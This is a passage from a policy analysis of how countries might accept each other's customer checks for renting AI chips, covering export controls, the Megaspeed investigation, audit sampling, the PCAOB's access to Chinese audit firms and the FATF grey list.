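B could also require resellers to ask where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. But B's inspectors enforce B's law, and if that law did not depend on the answer, they would have little reason to check it. Resellers would then have little to fear from getting it wrong.

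Singapore's approach to chip sales suggests a partial solution. Its export controls mostly follow multilateral agreements and UN sanctions, according to WorldECR (2025). Its home affairs minister says the country will investigate and act on only breaches of its own laws (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls*). But lying to a supplier can be a crime in Singapore even if the supplier was asking because of an American export control. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud in cases reportedly linked to restricted Nvidia chips.

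B could do the same for cloud customers without sharing C's policy on China. It would only have to punish customers who lied about their parent companies and require resellers to ask about them, because a customer who was never asked could buy without lying.

### Accepting the facts but not the decision

C could then accept B's facts and apply its own policy to them. Three examples show how well this might work.

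In the first case, the reseller's file names an ultimate parent with its headquarters in Shanghai. C can require a licence even if B does not, and can change this policy later without renegotiating. The United States has changed how it treats Chinese buyers over time. Kenyon reports that it approved nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

The second customer moved its registered head office from Shanghai to Singapore last year, but its founders and most of its engineers are still in China. Deciding where a company has its headquarters can require judgement. The reseller records Singapore, which may be correct under B's law, but C might consider the real headquarters to be in Shanghai. C would need the evidence behind the reseller's entry, such as where senior managers work and where the board meets.

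In the third case, B's rules did not require the reseller to ask about a parent company, so the agreement would save C's provider only the work of confirming the company's registration and directors.

The arrangement therefore works well for the first customer, less well for the second and hardly at all for the third. Shared definitions and a few extra questions could solve most of these problems, but B might object to collecting facts that it considers useful only for enforcing C's embargo. The EU, for example, forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran.

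### The Megaspeed case

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips for AI data centres, shows how two governments can investigate the same company for different reasons. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed for possible export violations in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In June 2025, American agents and Singapore law enforcement officials inspected the company together and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

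Singapore had opened its own investigation in February 2025, and it says no other country requested it. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) describes the suspected offences as possible false declarations about server purchases. *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026) reports that the investigation was still under way as of late November 2026 and that Singapore was also working with the United States on enforcement.

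On 23 November the United States announced that it was adding Megaspeed to the Entity List (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). It also added six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. The listing did not state that any chips had been diverted, and no criminal charges against Megaspeed were publicly known as of early December.

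The allegations go further than these official findings. Megaspeed allegedly helped move restricted chips into China. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, one of the seven listed companies, ran Nvidia chips at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, for the Chinese company Alibaba.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of violations, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). This is the company's own account, and the American departments' joint statement does not include their inspection's findings. Nvidia has also said the claims of diversion to China were investigated and debunked. Alibaba says its Singapore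 subsidiary Apex, another of the seven, never diverted restricted chips.

Settling each allegation would require different evidence. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Finding every chip where it should be would be good evidence against smuggling, but it would not show who had been using the chips remotely. Establishing that would require customer contracts, payment records and login data.

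Sending chips and renting them out also raise different legal questions. Until 19 November 2026, US export rules generally restricted sending advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies, but not renting chips to them. So even if the report about Johor is accurate, whether the arrangement was legal might depend on who owned the company that received the chips and what the parties told the supplier.

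Singapore could find that all the declarations were true without settling whether the United States should have restricted the company. It could also find that someone had lied, even if no chip ever reached a prohibited user. A criminal conviction needs proof, but the United States could put the companies on its list because of a risk. Similarly, C might want to exclude a customer because of suspicions that would not justify any action under B's law.

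Malaysia followed the American decision by advising data centres not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). The United States did not state in its published rule which chips, if any, had reached unauthorised users. Malaysia may have received more information privately, but on the public record it accepted a foreign decision without the facts behind it, rather than accepting the facts and making its own decision. It had a strong incentive to do so, given the new American threats against countries that tolerated evasion.

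### The weakest checker

The main objection to recognition is that a customer with something to hide could get verified in the country with the worst checks and then be accepted in every other participating country. Suppose three countries miss 2 percent, 5 percent and 20 percent of the customers who should be excluded but hide the reason. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published such error rates for cloud checks.

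Without recognition, a disguised customer could apply in all three countries. If the checks' errors were independent, the chance of getting into at least one would be about 25.5 percent:

1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 0.255

With recognition, the customer could apply only in the third country and have a 20 percent chance of getting into all three.

| Chance of entering | No recognition, applies in all three | Recognition, applies only in the third | Recognition, can try all three |
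|---|---|---|---|
| The strictest country | 2% | 20% | 25.5% |
| The middle country | 5% | 20% | 25.5% |
| The laxest country | 20% | 20% | 25.5% |
| At least one country | 25.5% | 20% | 25.5% |
| All three countries | 0.02% | 20% | 25.5% |

The customer's best chance of finding chips somewhere is 25.5 percent with or without recognition. If the three countries also agreed that a refusal in one counted in all of them, the customer would have only one attempt, and its best chance would fall to 20 percent.

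The strictest country, however, would be much worse off. Its own checks miss one disguised customer in 50, but under mutual recognition at least one in five would get in. A disguised customer's chance of getting into all three countries would rise from one in 5,000 to at least one in five.

How much this matters depends on where the chips are. If the laxest country had enough for the customer's project, the other two countries' strict checks would not have prevented it even without recognition. But if the customer wanted 20,000 chips and the laxest country had only 2,000 for rent, recognition could allow a much larger project.

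The strictest country would also have to weigh the extra risk against the savings. Suppose 10,000 companies apply, ten of them are disguised, and each repeated check costs $500. Recognition would save $5 million. If all the applicants came through the third country, about two disguised customers would get in, compared with an average of 0.2 under the strictest country's own checks. The saving would be about $2.8 million for each additional disguised customer:

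$5,000,000 ÷ (2 − 0.2) ≈ $2,800,000

If news of the easier route attracted 50 disguised customers, about ten would get in, and the saving would fall to roughly $500,000 for each one admitted. A government might accept that for customers renting a few chips to run a chatbot, but not for customers who could train a dangerous model.

### When a second check adds little

Defenders of mutual recognition can reply that repeated checks achieve less than critics think. A second check adds protection only if it catches customers the first one missed.

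Suppose 1,000 disguised customers apply through B, whose checks miss 200 of them. C then repeats the checks, and its own method normally misses 5 percent of disguised customers. If the errors are independent, C will miss only ten of the 200:

200 × 0.05 = 10

But the 200 got past B because they had good forgeries or well-hidden parent companies, and these may deceive C too. C's method would miss 50 of the original 1,000 if it checked them all, and in the worst case all 50 would be among the 200 that B missed. C's repeated check would then let through 50 customers instead of ten. If C only read the same documents in the same way as B, it would miss all 200.

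The reply is therefore strongest when both countries use the same methods and sources. It is weaker when C is much better at detecting disguised customers, because even in the worst case C's own method would stop 150 of B's 200 mistakes. A country has little to lose from giving up its check if that check is no better than its partners', and more to lose the stricter the check is.

C might also do better if its providers accepted B's evidence of registration and directors and used the time saved to search the corporate filings of possible parent companies.

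### Do companies move to laxer countries?

Banking research suggests that the weakest-checker problem is real but limited. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) found strong evidence of regulatory arbitrage, in which banks move funds to countries with fewer regulations. The effect was much stronger when the receiving country was developed and protected property and creditors well, so lax rules alone did not attract large flows.

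Strict rules at home can also change what banks do abroad. Ongena, Popov and Udell (2013), in *When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play*, studied lending by 155 banks to 9,613 companies in 16 countries. Banks that faced tighter restrictions on their activities at home tended to have lower lending standards abroad, especially if their home supervision was less efficient.

Moving to a country with weaker rules is not always harmful. Karolyi and Taboada (*Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, 2015) examined 916 cross-border takeovers and found that buyers tended to come from countries with stricter regulation than the home countries of the banks they bought. But share prices generally rose more when the buyer came from a stricter country, which they thought was more consistent with benign than destructive arbitrage. However, investors' gains may not reflect risks to the public.

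These studies cover banks' money and rules such as limits on banks' activities, so they are only indirect evidence about customer checks. A cloud customer could probably move more easily than a bank, since it can rent chips in another country without opening an office there. But it still needs a country with plenty of advanced chips, reliable electricity and a provider it trusts with its data. If the banking pattern holds, a country that is a well-run computing centre but has weak customer checks is a greater concern than a remote haven with few chips.

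The American remote-access rule limits this kind of arbitrage, because renting the same chips in a country without customer checks does not exempt a Chinese company from it. The company may be less likely to be caught there, though.

Recognition could make lax checks more profitable. Suppose country B has 5,000 chips for rent and country C has 200,000. Today, a careless reseller in B may be able to give a customer who hides their identity access to only B's 5,000 chips. If C accepted B's checks, the same reseller could offer all 205,000, and B's regulator might come under pressure not to interfere with a growing business.

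## How could one country audit checks made in another?

A country could audit foreign customer checks by reviewing the law behind them, assessing the foreign supervisor, inspecting providers and resellers, reading a sample of their customer files, and sending testers who pose as customers. These steps can expose missing documents and careless resellers, but are much less likely to catch a few customers with convincing forgeries. Most also need the other government's permission. China obstructed American inspections of its audit firms for more than a decade, and agreed to full access only after a US law put Chinese companies at risk of removal from American stock exchanges.

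No government is known to audit another country's cloud customer checks. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that the United States and the EU had not developed robust random inspections to see whether companies comply with even domestic AI rules. The American inspections in China concerned company accounts, so they are only an analogy.

### The steps of an audit

As before, a reseller in country B checks the customer, and country C has to decide whether to accept the check.

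| Step | What it can find | What it can miss | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the law | Missing duties, such as no rule on parent companies | Rules that nobody enforces | C's officials |
| Assessment of the supervisor | Too few inspectors, visits or penalties | Inspections that look thorough but overlook bad checks | C's officials, or a team from several countries |
| Inspection of resellers | Poor procedures, untrained staff, unlisted customers | Problems that staff hide | B's regulator, a joint team or accredited private auditors |
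| Sampling of customer files | Missing documents, outdated ownership details | Convincing forgeries | B's regulator, a joint team or accredited private auditors |
| Test purchases | Resellers that skip their checks | Rare failures | B's regulator, or C's with B's permission |
| Follow-up | Faults that resellers have not corrected | New faults | B's regulator, reporting to C |

C's officials can do most of the legal review from published texts. To assess B's supervisor, they need figures that the supervisor may not publish, such as how many inspectors it has. If B had 200 resellers and four inspectors who could each complete ten inspections a year, it could inspect each reseller about once every five years. C's officials could also watch an inspection, as American officials did when they assessed Europe's medicine inspectorates.

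At a reseller, inspectors could follow a few recent orders from application to approval and ask staff why they admitted each customer. They should also confirm that the customer list is complete, because a sample cannot include a customer who is not on the list. The provider in C can help, since it meters all the chips the reseller uses. If the provider billed the reseller for 10 million chip-hours last year and the listed customers used only 9 million, the reseller has to explain the other million.

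B's regulator knows the local language and can legally demand documents, but it would partly be judging its own work. A joint team would be more independent and more expensive. Private auditors could visit more resellers, but a reseller that chooses and pays its own auditor may choose a lenient one. C could insist on assigning the auditors itself, but someone would still have to check their work.

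### How many files to read

Suppose 1 percent of a reseller's files are defective and the inspectors pick files at random. Each file has a 99 percent chance of being sound, so the chance that all of *n* files are sound is 0.99<sup>n</sup>. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one defective file, the inspectors need to bring that figure down to 5 percent:

0.99<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

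They therefore need to read 299 files. The number is almost the same whether the reseller has 10,000 customers or a million, though about 260 files would be enough if it had only 1,000.

If all 299 files are sound, the inspectors can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent of the reseller's files are defective. For a reseller with 10,000 customers, almost 100 files could still be defective.

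The calculation assumes that the customer list is complete, that the selection is random and that the reseller cannot repair a file after learning that inspectors want it. Above all, it assumes that inspectors recognise a defective file when they read it. They will notice a missing passport, but a file with a well-forged share register looks sound. Inspectors need to read 598 files if they recognise only half of the defective ones, and no sample is large enough if they recognise none.

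Disguised customers are also likely to be rarer than careless paperwork. If ten of 10,000 customers are disguised, a random sample of 299 files has about a 26 percent chance of including at least one. If inspectors recognise only one in ten of the disguised customers whose files they check, their chance of catching any falls to about 3 percent.

C would do better to focus on the customers who could do the most harm. If only 40 of the 10,000 rent more than 12 million TPP, inspectors can read all 40 files and look for each customer's parent companies in foreign corporate filings. They can use the random sample for the remaining customers, to check whether the reseller is generally careful.

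### Test purchases and follow-up

In a test purchase, an auditor poses as a customer and tries to rent chips using incomplete or false details, as researchers have posed as buyers of shell companies. The auditor already knows what is wrong with the application, so does not have to recognise a forgery in a file.

A few attempts can identify a careless reseller. If it admits 20 percent of disguised customers, ten independent attempts have about an 89 percent chance of getting at least one through:

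1 − 0.80<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.89

If a provider's checks admit 2 percent of test attempts, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 18 percent, so ten failed attempts would be weak evidence that a determined customer could not eventually succeed.

Auditors would need fake companies that look real, with registrations and some business history, and resellers might warn one another about any they discovered. The auditors could limit the cost by cancelling each order after the reseller approved it but before the rental began. They should also send some honest applicants from unfamiliar countries, because otherwise a reseller could pass every test by rejecting all customers from those countries.

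B's regulator would normally have to make the purchases or authorise C's staff to make them, without telling the resellers. C could not simply send its own officials, because using forged documents may be a crime in B even for a test. Some countries also punish foreign officials who carry out official acts on their territory without permission, as Switzerland does under Article 271 of its criminal code.

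After the audit, a reseller should correct each faulty file and the cause of the fault. If it missed parent companies because its application form did not ask about them, it should change the form and recheck every customer who used the old one. C could then ask for a new sample, preferably of customers who joined after the change.

### American inspectors and Chinese audit firms

Companies on American stock exchanges must have an outside accounting firm audit their accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects these firms in more than 50 jurisdictions. Its inspectors read the firms' work papers, which record what the auditors checked and why they accepted a company's figures. In the cloud example, the reseller is like the audit firm and its customer files are like the work papers.

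China long obstructed US inspections on the mainland and in Hong Kong. The two countries were already negotiating in 2011, when an American delegation planned to meet China's finance ministry and securities regulator, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Two deals failed before one worked, according to Bamboo Works' *U.S. Gives High Marks to First Inspections of New York-listed Chinese Companies*.

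Chinese authorities cited laws on state secrets and national security. Mondaq's *Integrity of Financial Reporting and Foreign Issuers* reports that the PCAOB once listed 224 companies whose auditors were in places where it faced obstacles to inspections, and 213 of them had auditors in China or Hong Kong. *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (Flook, 2021) recounts that China insisted on reviewing work papers before the Americans saw them, and on giving access only under a cooperative agreement. The demand for an agreement was not unusual in itself, since the PCAOB had agreements with more than 20 other foreign authorities and could carry out inspections under them.

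In December 2020 the United States adopted the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. Under the Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would ban trading in a company if, for three consecutive years, it used auditors that the PCAOB found it could not fully inspect because of a foreign government. The PCAOB (2021) made its first such finding about mainland China and Hong Kong the following December. Over 13 months, 15 audit firms there had signed reports for 191 companies worth about $1.9 trillion in total.

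The SEC's head of international affairs, YJ Fischer, said in May 2022 that national-security reasons for withholding audit papers were "questionable at best", according to *China-Based Companies* (2022). FindKnowDo's *SEC Director Emphasizes Importance of Chinese Auditor Compliance with PCAOB Requirements* reports that Fischer also suggested China could take companies off American exchanges if it considered their information too sensitive to show. That August, five large state-owned Chinese companies announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange.

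On 26 August the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. Under its terms, American inspectors could choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting Chinese authorities, see complete work papers and keep what they needed, and interview everyone who had worked on the audits. Erica Williams, who then chaired the PCAOB, said the real test would be whether these terms held in practice.

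### How the inspectors tested the agreement

More than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks that autumn. China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection, according to the South China Morning Post's *US regulators complete inspection of US-listed Chinese firms’ audit records*.

According to its *FACT SHEET* (2022), the PCAOB chose to inspect two firms, KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong, and deliberately included audits of the kinds China had previously withheld, such as those of large state-owned companies. Inspectors started with five audits and added three more as they learned about the firms' work. The additions made the test stronger, because a firm has less time to tidy up papers requested partway through an inspection. Chinese authorities handed over everything without redactions, arranged the interviews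 and met two deadlines for transferring copies.

On 15 December the PCAOB (2022) withdrew its finding against China. Williams said this was not "a clean bill of health" for the audit firms, because the decision was about access, not the quality of their work.

The PCAOB (2023) reported serious deficiencies in all four audits it inspected at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. Inspectors believed the auditors in all seven cases had not gathered enough evidence to support their work. The PCAOB said such results were common in countries it was inspecting for the first time.

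The PCAOB could not have made these findings by reading China's auditing rules. The findings do not show that the companies' accounts were false, just as an incomplete customer file may belong to an honest customer. The inspectors also chose only eight audits, partly on the basis of risk, so the seven deficient ones do not show that the same share of all Chinese audits was deficient.

The firms had a year to correct weaknesses in their quality control, after which the PCAOB could publish any that remained. It also expanded its inspections beyond the first two firms, which audited 40 percent of the relevant market, and expected to reach 99 percent by the end of 2023. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that the list for the second round included audits of about a dozen companies, among them Tencent Music, Didi and NetEase.

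Penalties followed, and in the first major settlements three firms and four individuals had to pay $7.9 million in total, according to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* on the sanctions. In July 2025 the PCAOB permanently barred a small Hong Kong firm over its audits of Luckin Coffee and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025). Three years of access had evidently not solved the problem at every firm, since the PCAOB later sanctioned another one whose September 2025 inspection report showed deficiencies in every audit reviewed, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues First Enforcement Order Since January*.

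Some evidence suggests that inspections improve audits. Gensler (2022), in *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms in China*, cites a 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux of foreign companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux found that PCAOB access was associated with better audits, whether or not the country had its own audit regulator. If the same held for cloud checks, inspections by C might be useful even where B already supervised its resellers.

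The arrangement was still working in late 2026. The PCAOB's undated page *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* lists no findings of obstruction in effect, and the PCAOB must reconsider at least once a year whether it is being obstructed. American officials still worry about the arrangement, though. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that the PCAOB would evaluate whether "there is robust access", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026).

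In October the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai and met Chinese regulators in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that this was the first visit to the mainland by a head of the PCAOB, and that the American side repeated that it would not lower its standards.

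### What made access possible

Williams said access was possible only because of the leverage Congress had created. The timing supports her claim, although she had a reason to flatter Congress. Negotiations had failed for more than a decade, and China signed less than two years after the law passed, when companies worth $1.9 trillion were at risk. In December 2022 Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two.

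Other factors probably helped. The inspectors worked in Hong Kong, so they could read mainland papers without operating on the mainland. The Chinese securities regulator arranged the witnesses' testimony and Chinese authorities transferred the documents, so China kept a formal role without choosing what the Americans saw. The departure of the five state-owned companies may also have removed some of the most sensitive future audits from the dispute. One case cannot show how much each factor mattered. The PCAOB's agreements elsewhere suggest that many governments will cooperate without such a threat.

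C's main leverage over B would be access to C's chips. If C had a large share of the world's rentable AI chips, B's resellers would lose a lot of business by refusing inspections. A country with few chips would have to rely on B's goodwill or negotiate alongside other countries.

Some Chinese companies responded to the American pressure by replacing their local auditors with firms in the United States or elsewhere, generally in the same international network, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Accounting Chief Warns Chinese Companies About Risks of Changing Auditors* (2022). The SEC's accounting chief questioned whether the new firms could properly take responsibility for the audits.

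A reseller in B could similarly sign its contracts through an affiliate in a country that C trusted, while the same staff in B kept checking the customers. C's right to inspect should therefore cover whoever made the check, not just the company that signed the contract.

### Laws that restrict access to customer files

Even a reseller that wants to cooperate may not be allowed to show its files to C. A company's file contains the names, addresses and passports of its directors and owners, which EU data protection law covers even though it does not generally protect information about companies. To send these details abroad, the reseller needs a legal basis such as an international agreement, but a foreign authority's demand is not enough by itself. An adequacy ruling in C's favour would make transfers easier, but the reseller would still need a lawful reason to disclose the data.

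Regulators can agree on safeguards. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board gave a favourable opinion on an arrangement for France's audit regulator to send personal data to the PCAOB. A similar arrangement for cloud checks could limit who in C saw the files, how long they kept copies and how else they used them. AI companies would probably want a promise that C would not pass their plans to competitors.

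Secrecy and blocking laws protect the state's interests as well as the customer's. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A French law of 1968, since amended, restricts giving foreign authorities commercial or technical information for use as evidence, except through channels such as treaties. A customer could not waive these laws as it could a confidentiality clause in its own contract, so B's government would have to approve the inspections, and perhaps change the law.

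### Ways to show less of a file

C's inspectors could read the files on site in B and leave without copies. This would reduce the risk of leaks, and B's officials could be present. But the inspectors would find it harder to compare the files with C's own information or to re-examine them when new evidence appeared. The PCAOB first inspected the papers in Hong Kong, but it insisted on keeping the information it needed.

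**Redacted files.** The reseller could remove home addresses and passport numbers, which inspectors often do not need. If it also removed the owners' names, inspectors could not look for undisclosed parent companies. It could instead replace each name with the same code in every file, so that inspectors would notice if one person owned several customers. Inspectors should still be able to demand some complete files of their choice, to check that the reseller had not redacted evidence of problems.

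**Answers to specific queries.** C could ask B's regulator whether a particular customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, and receive only a yes or no. This reveals very little, and is useful when C already suspects a customer. It is a poor substitute for an audit because C has to trust the answer, as the American banks did when they asked Danske about its Estonian customers.

The simplest cryptographic proof uses digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from files. Each month the reseller could add random data to every customer file, compute the fingerprints and send them to C. C could learn practically nothing about the customers from the fingerprints, but if the reseller later changed a file, its fingerprint would no longer match. Inspectors who chose 299 files could tell whether the reseller had altered any of them since the last monthly deadline. Software companies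 have used such fingerprints for decades.

Zero-knowledge proofs, a more ambitious option, let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For instance, a reseller might prove that a customer's signed ownership record lists no parent company in an arms-embargoed country, without naming the customer or its owners. The cryptocurrency Zcash has used such proofs since 2016 to hide payment details, and in 2025 Google added them to its digital wallet so people could prove their age without giving their date of birth.

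Proving someone's age is easier than proving ownership, because a government has already recorded the date of birth in a standard form. Ownership information may be spread across registers in several countries, many of which do not issue digitally signed records. No cloud regulator is publicly known to use zero-knowledge proofs to audit customer files. A valid proof, like a signed credential, would not show that the ownership record was true.

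Proving what a customer does with the chips is harder still. Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably recognise some kinds of work, such as training a large model. But in 2024 a provider needed direct access to a customer's code and data to confirm what data the customer had trained on, or whether it had run a particular safety test. They suggested that "confidential computing", which processes data inside protected hardware that the provider cannot see into, might eventually let customers prove such facts, but only after more research and development.

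## How would recognition be suspended or withdrawn?

A country could stop accepting checks on one customer, checks from one reseller, or all checks from another country. It could move quickly against a customer or reseller, because a mistake would hurt few others. Ending recognition of a whole country would disrupt many honest customers, so it would call for stronger evidence, longer notice and a plan for rentals already under way.

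The closest precedent for naming whole countries is the FATF's "grey list" of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Researchers disagree about how much being listed harms a country.

### One customer, one reseller or a whole country

A suspension lasts until the fault is fixed. After a withdrawal, country B would have to apply again. The table shows how country C might handle each case, with illustrative time limits.

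| | One customer | One reseller | A whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A forged document or hidden parent company | Many defective files, failed test purchases or a refused inspection | Weaker laws, obstructed audits or poor supervision of many resellers |
| Evidence | Suspicion to pause a rental, proof to end it | A sample of files that C chose | Audits of several resellers, or the text of a new law |
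| Notice | None before a pause, but reasons soon after | 30 days to correct mistakes, none for deception | Six months, except in an emergency |
| Appeal | To C's regulator, within days | To C's regulator, then its courts | To a joint committee or independent panel |
| Customers already admitted | Others carry on as before | The provider rechecks them | C's providers recheck them, largest first |
| Jobs already running | Pause | Pause only large or suspicious ones | Pause only large or suspicious ones |

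C could also punish one of its own providers by barring it from using foreign files, for instance if the provider had ignored obvious warning signs.

Notice is hardest to arrange when the case concerns a single customer. A customer warned of an investigation could copy its model and leave. But an honest customer cannot defend itself without knowing what C suspects, and C's evidence may come from an intelligence service that will not release it. C could at least name the fact in dispute, such as the identity of the customer's parent company, and let the customer supply documents about it.

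C would also have to decide whether to reject only new checks or old ones too. There are precedents for both. The EU rejected even existing Swiss medical-device certificates, whereas the American remote-access rule gave data centres 90 days to get licences for restricted companies they already served.

Pausing a training job wastes little work, because developers regularly save a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint, and can restart from it. The provider should keep that copy on its own machines until the customer passes a new check, because C could not recover a model that a disguised customer had taken away. Pausing a service that people are using, such as a hospital's AI system, does immediate harm, so C might let such services continue with a limit on the number of chips they use.

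### A defect in country B's checks

Suppose C's inspectors discover that B's three largest resellers use the same faulty ownership database, which records "no parent" whenever it fails to find one. C's providers have accepted 600 customers from these resellers, and 45 of them rent more than 12 million TPP. The company from country A is one of the 45 and is ten days into its 30-day rental of 2,000 chips.

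C's providers can recheck six customers each working day. Rechecking all 600 would take 100 working days, and many short rentals would end before then, so the providers begin with the 45.

| Day | What the authorities and companies do | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C informs B and suspends acceptance of ownership information from the three resellers for up to 60 days | The 45 large rentals pause and the other 555 continue |
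| 4 | The provider traces the parents of the company from A through foreign corporate filings and finds no problem | The company's job resumes |
| 10 | C's providers finish the 45 checks: 42 customers pass, two have restricted parents and one refuses to answer | Three rentals end, subject to appeal |
| 30 | B's regulator makes the resellers replace the database and recheck the other 555 customers; one reseller misses the deadline | Customers of the late reseller may move to another |
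| 60 | Inspectors from both countries sample the new files and find them sound | C accepts files from two resellers again and extends the suspension of the third |

C continues to accept the resellers' evidence of registration and directors throughout, because the database did not affect it.

The company from A did nothing wrong but lost three days:

2,000 chips × 24 hours × 3 days = 144,000 chip-hours

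That is a tenth of its rental. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the idle chips would cost $288,000. Contracts would have to specify whether the customer, the provider or the reseller pays. If the reseller always pays, it has a reason to test its database, but one such mistake might bankrupt a small reseller.

### How a country enters and leaves the grey list

The FATF moves much more slowly than this and gives a country several chances to avoid each penalty. A country is reviewed mainly because of a bad mutual evaluation. Under the FATF's procedures as of October 2024, 15 or more unsatisfactory ratings for its laws are enough for a review, as are low ratings in six of the 11 areas of effectiveness.

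The FATF gives priority to its members, high-income countries, and countries with financial sectors above $10 billion. It normally leaves out the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk. When it announced these criteria, the FATF (2024) expected them to halve the number of low-capacity countries it would list in the next round.

A country then usually has a year to fix its main problems. If it makes too little progress, a regional group of experts draws up an action plan with deadlines. The country joins the grey list when its government makes a high-level political commitment to the plan, according to an FATF guide (2025). Iraq joined in June 2026, 19 months after its evaluation report was adopted.

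To leave the FATF's increased monitoring list, a country must complete its plan and pass an inspection. At least five people visit, normally for two days, and meet officials, companies and a minister to confirm that the reforms are in place and likely to last. FATF members then decide by consensus whether to remove the country. On 30 October 2026 the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Côte d'Ivoire had spent two years on the list and the Democratic Republic of the Congo four.

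A country that makes too little progress, or refuses to commit to a plan, risks being moved to the list commonly called the black list. The FATF asks its members to have their banks apply stricter checks to such a country, and may later call for countermeasures. In October the black list contained Iran and North Korea, which face countermeasures, and Myanmar, which faces only stricter checks.

The FATF does not always escalate when deadlines pass. Cameroon and Haiti had missed all their deadlines by June 2026 but stayed on the grey list. In October the FATF put Vietnam "on notice" for slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*). Public statements need consensus, so a few members can block a harsher statement.

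Officially, a grey listing changes little for other countries. The FATF (2026) asks governments to include its findings in their own risk assessments, but it does not call for stricter checks on grey-listed countries and opposes cutting off whole classes of customers. The US Treasury's financial crime unit tells American banks to consider the FATF's lists when they review their policies. The EU goes further and requires stricter checks for most countries on either list.

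A cloud version of this process would suit slow problems, such as a regulator with too few inspectors, but not emergencies. In 19 months, a customer hiding its identity could complete 19 consecutive 30-day rentals.

### How much does a listing hurt?

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that foreign capital inflows fell by 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP when a country was added to the grey list. For a country that produces $10 billion a quarter, this means about $760 million less each quarter.

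The researchers began with 89 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. Missing data reduced the main sample to 81, of which 28 had been on the list. Many other things affect investment, from American interest rates to a country's credit rating, and the researchers had 2,842 possible control variables. They chose among these with lasso, a statistical method that keeps the variables that best predict an outcome and discards the rest. They ran it once to find what predicted capital flows and again to find what predicted a listing, then estimated the effect of listing while controlling for every variable selected in either run.

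The size of the estimated fall depends partly on the period measured. The main estimate covers three quarters on either side of the announcement, because investors may anticipate a listing or react late. The fall was 4.8 percent with one quarter on either side and 8.2 percent with four. Listings made up only about 0.7 percent of the observations, so a few unusual countries could have a large influence. When the researchers rebalanced the sample in several ways, their estimates ranged from 6.3 to 7.5 percent. But even with thousands of control variables, they cannot rule out that investors were reacting to the same bad news as the FATF.

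A later study, Lagarda and Verastegui's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026), found a much smaller effect. It examined 86 countries, 45 of which had been listed, and estimated that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $130 million to $260 million a quarter in the same example. It also looked for a sudden change at the date of publication and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The data leave out money that moved into informal channels or cryptocurrencies, so total flows may have fallen less.

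Other researchers doubt that listing has any general effect. In *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) reran models that had seemed to show investors leaving listed countries. In the later published version, they found no correlation between listing and financial harm across four measures of financial flows. Earlier studies had mixed results. One, cited by Kida and Paetzold, found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer international payments, while two others found little consistent effect.

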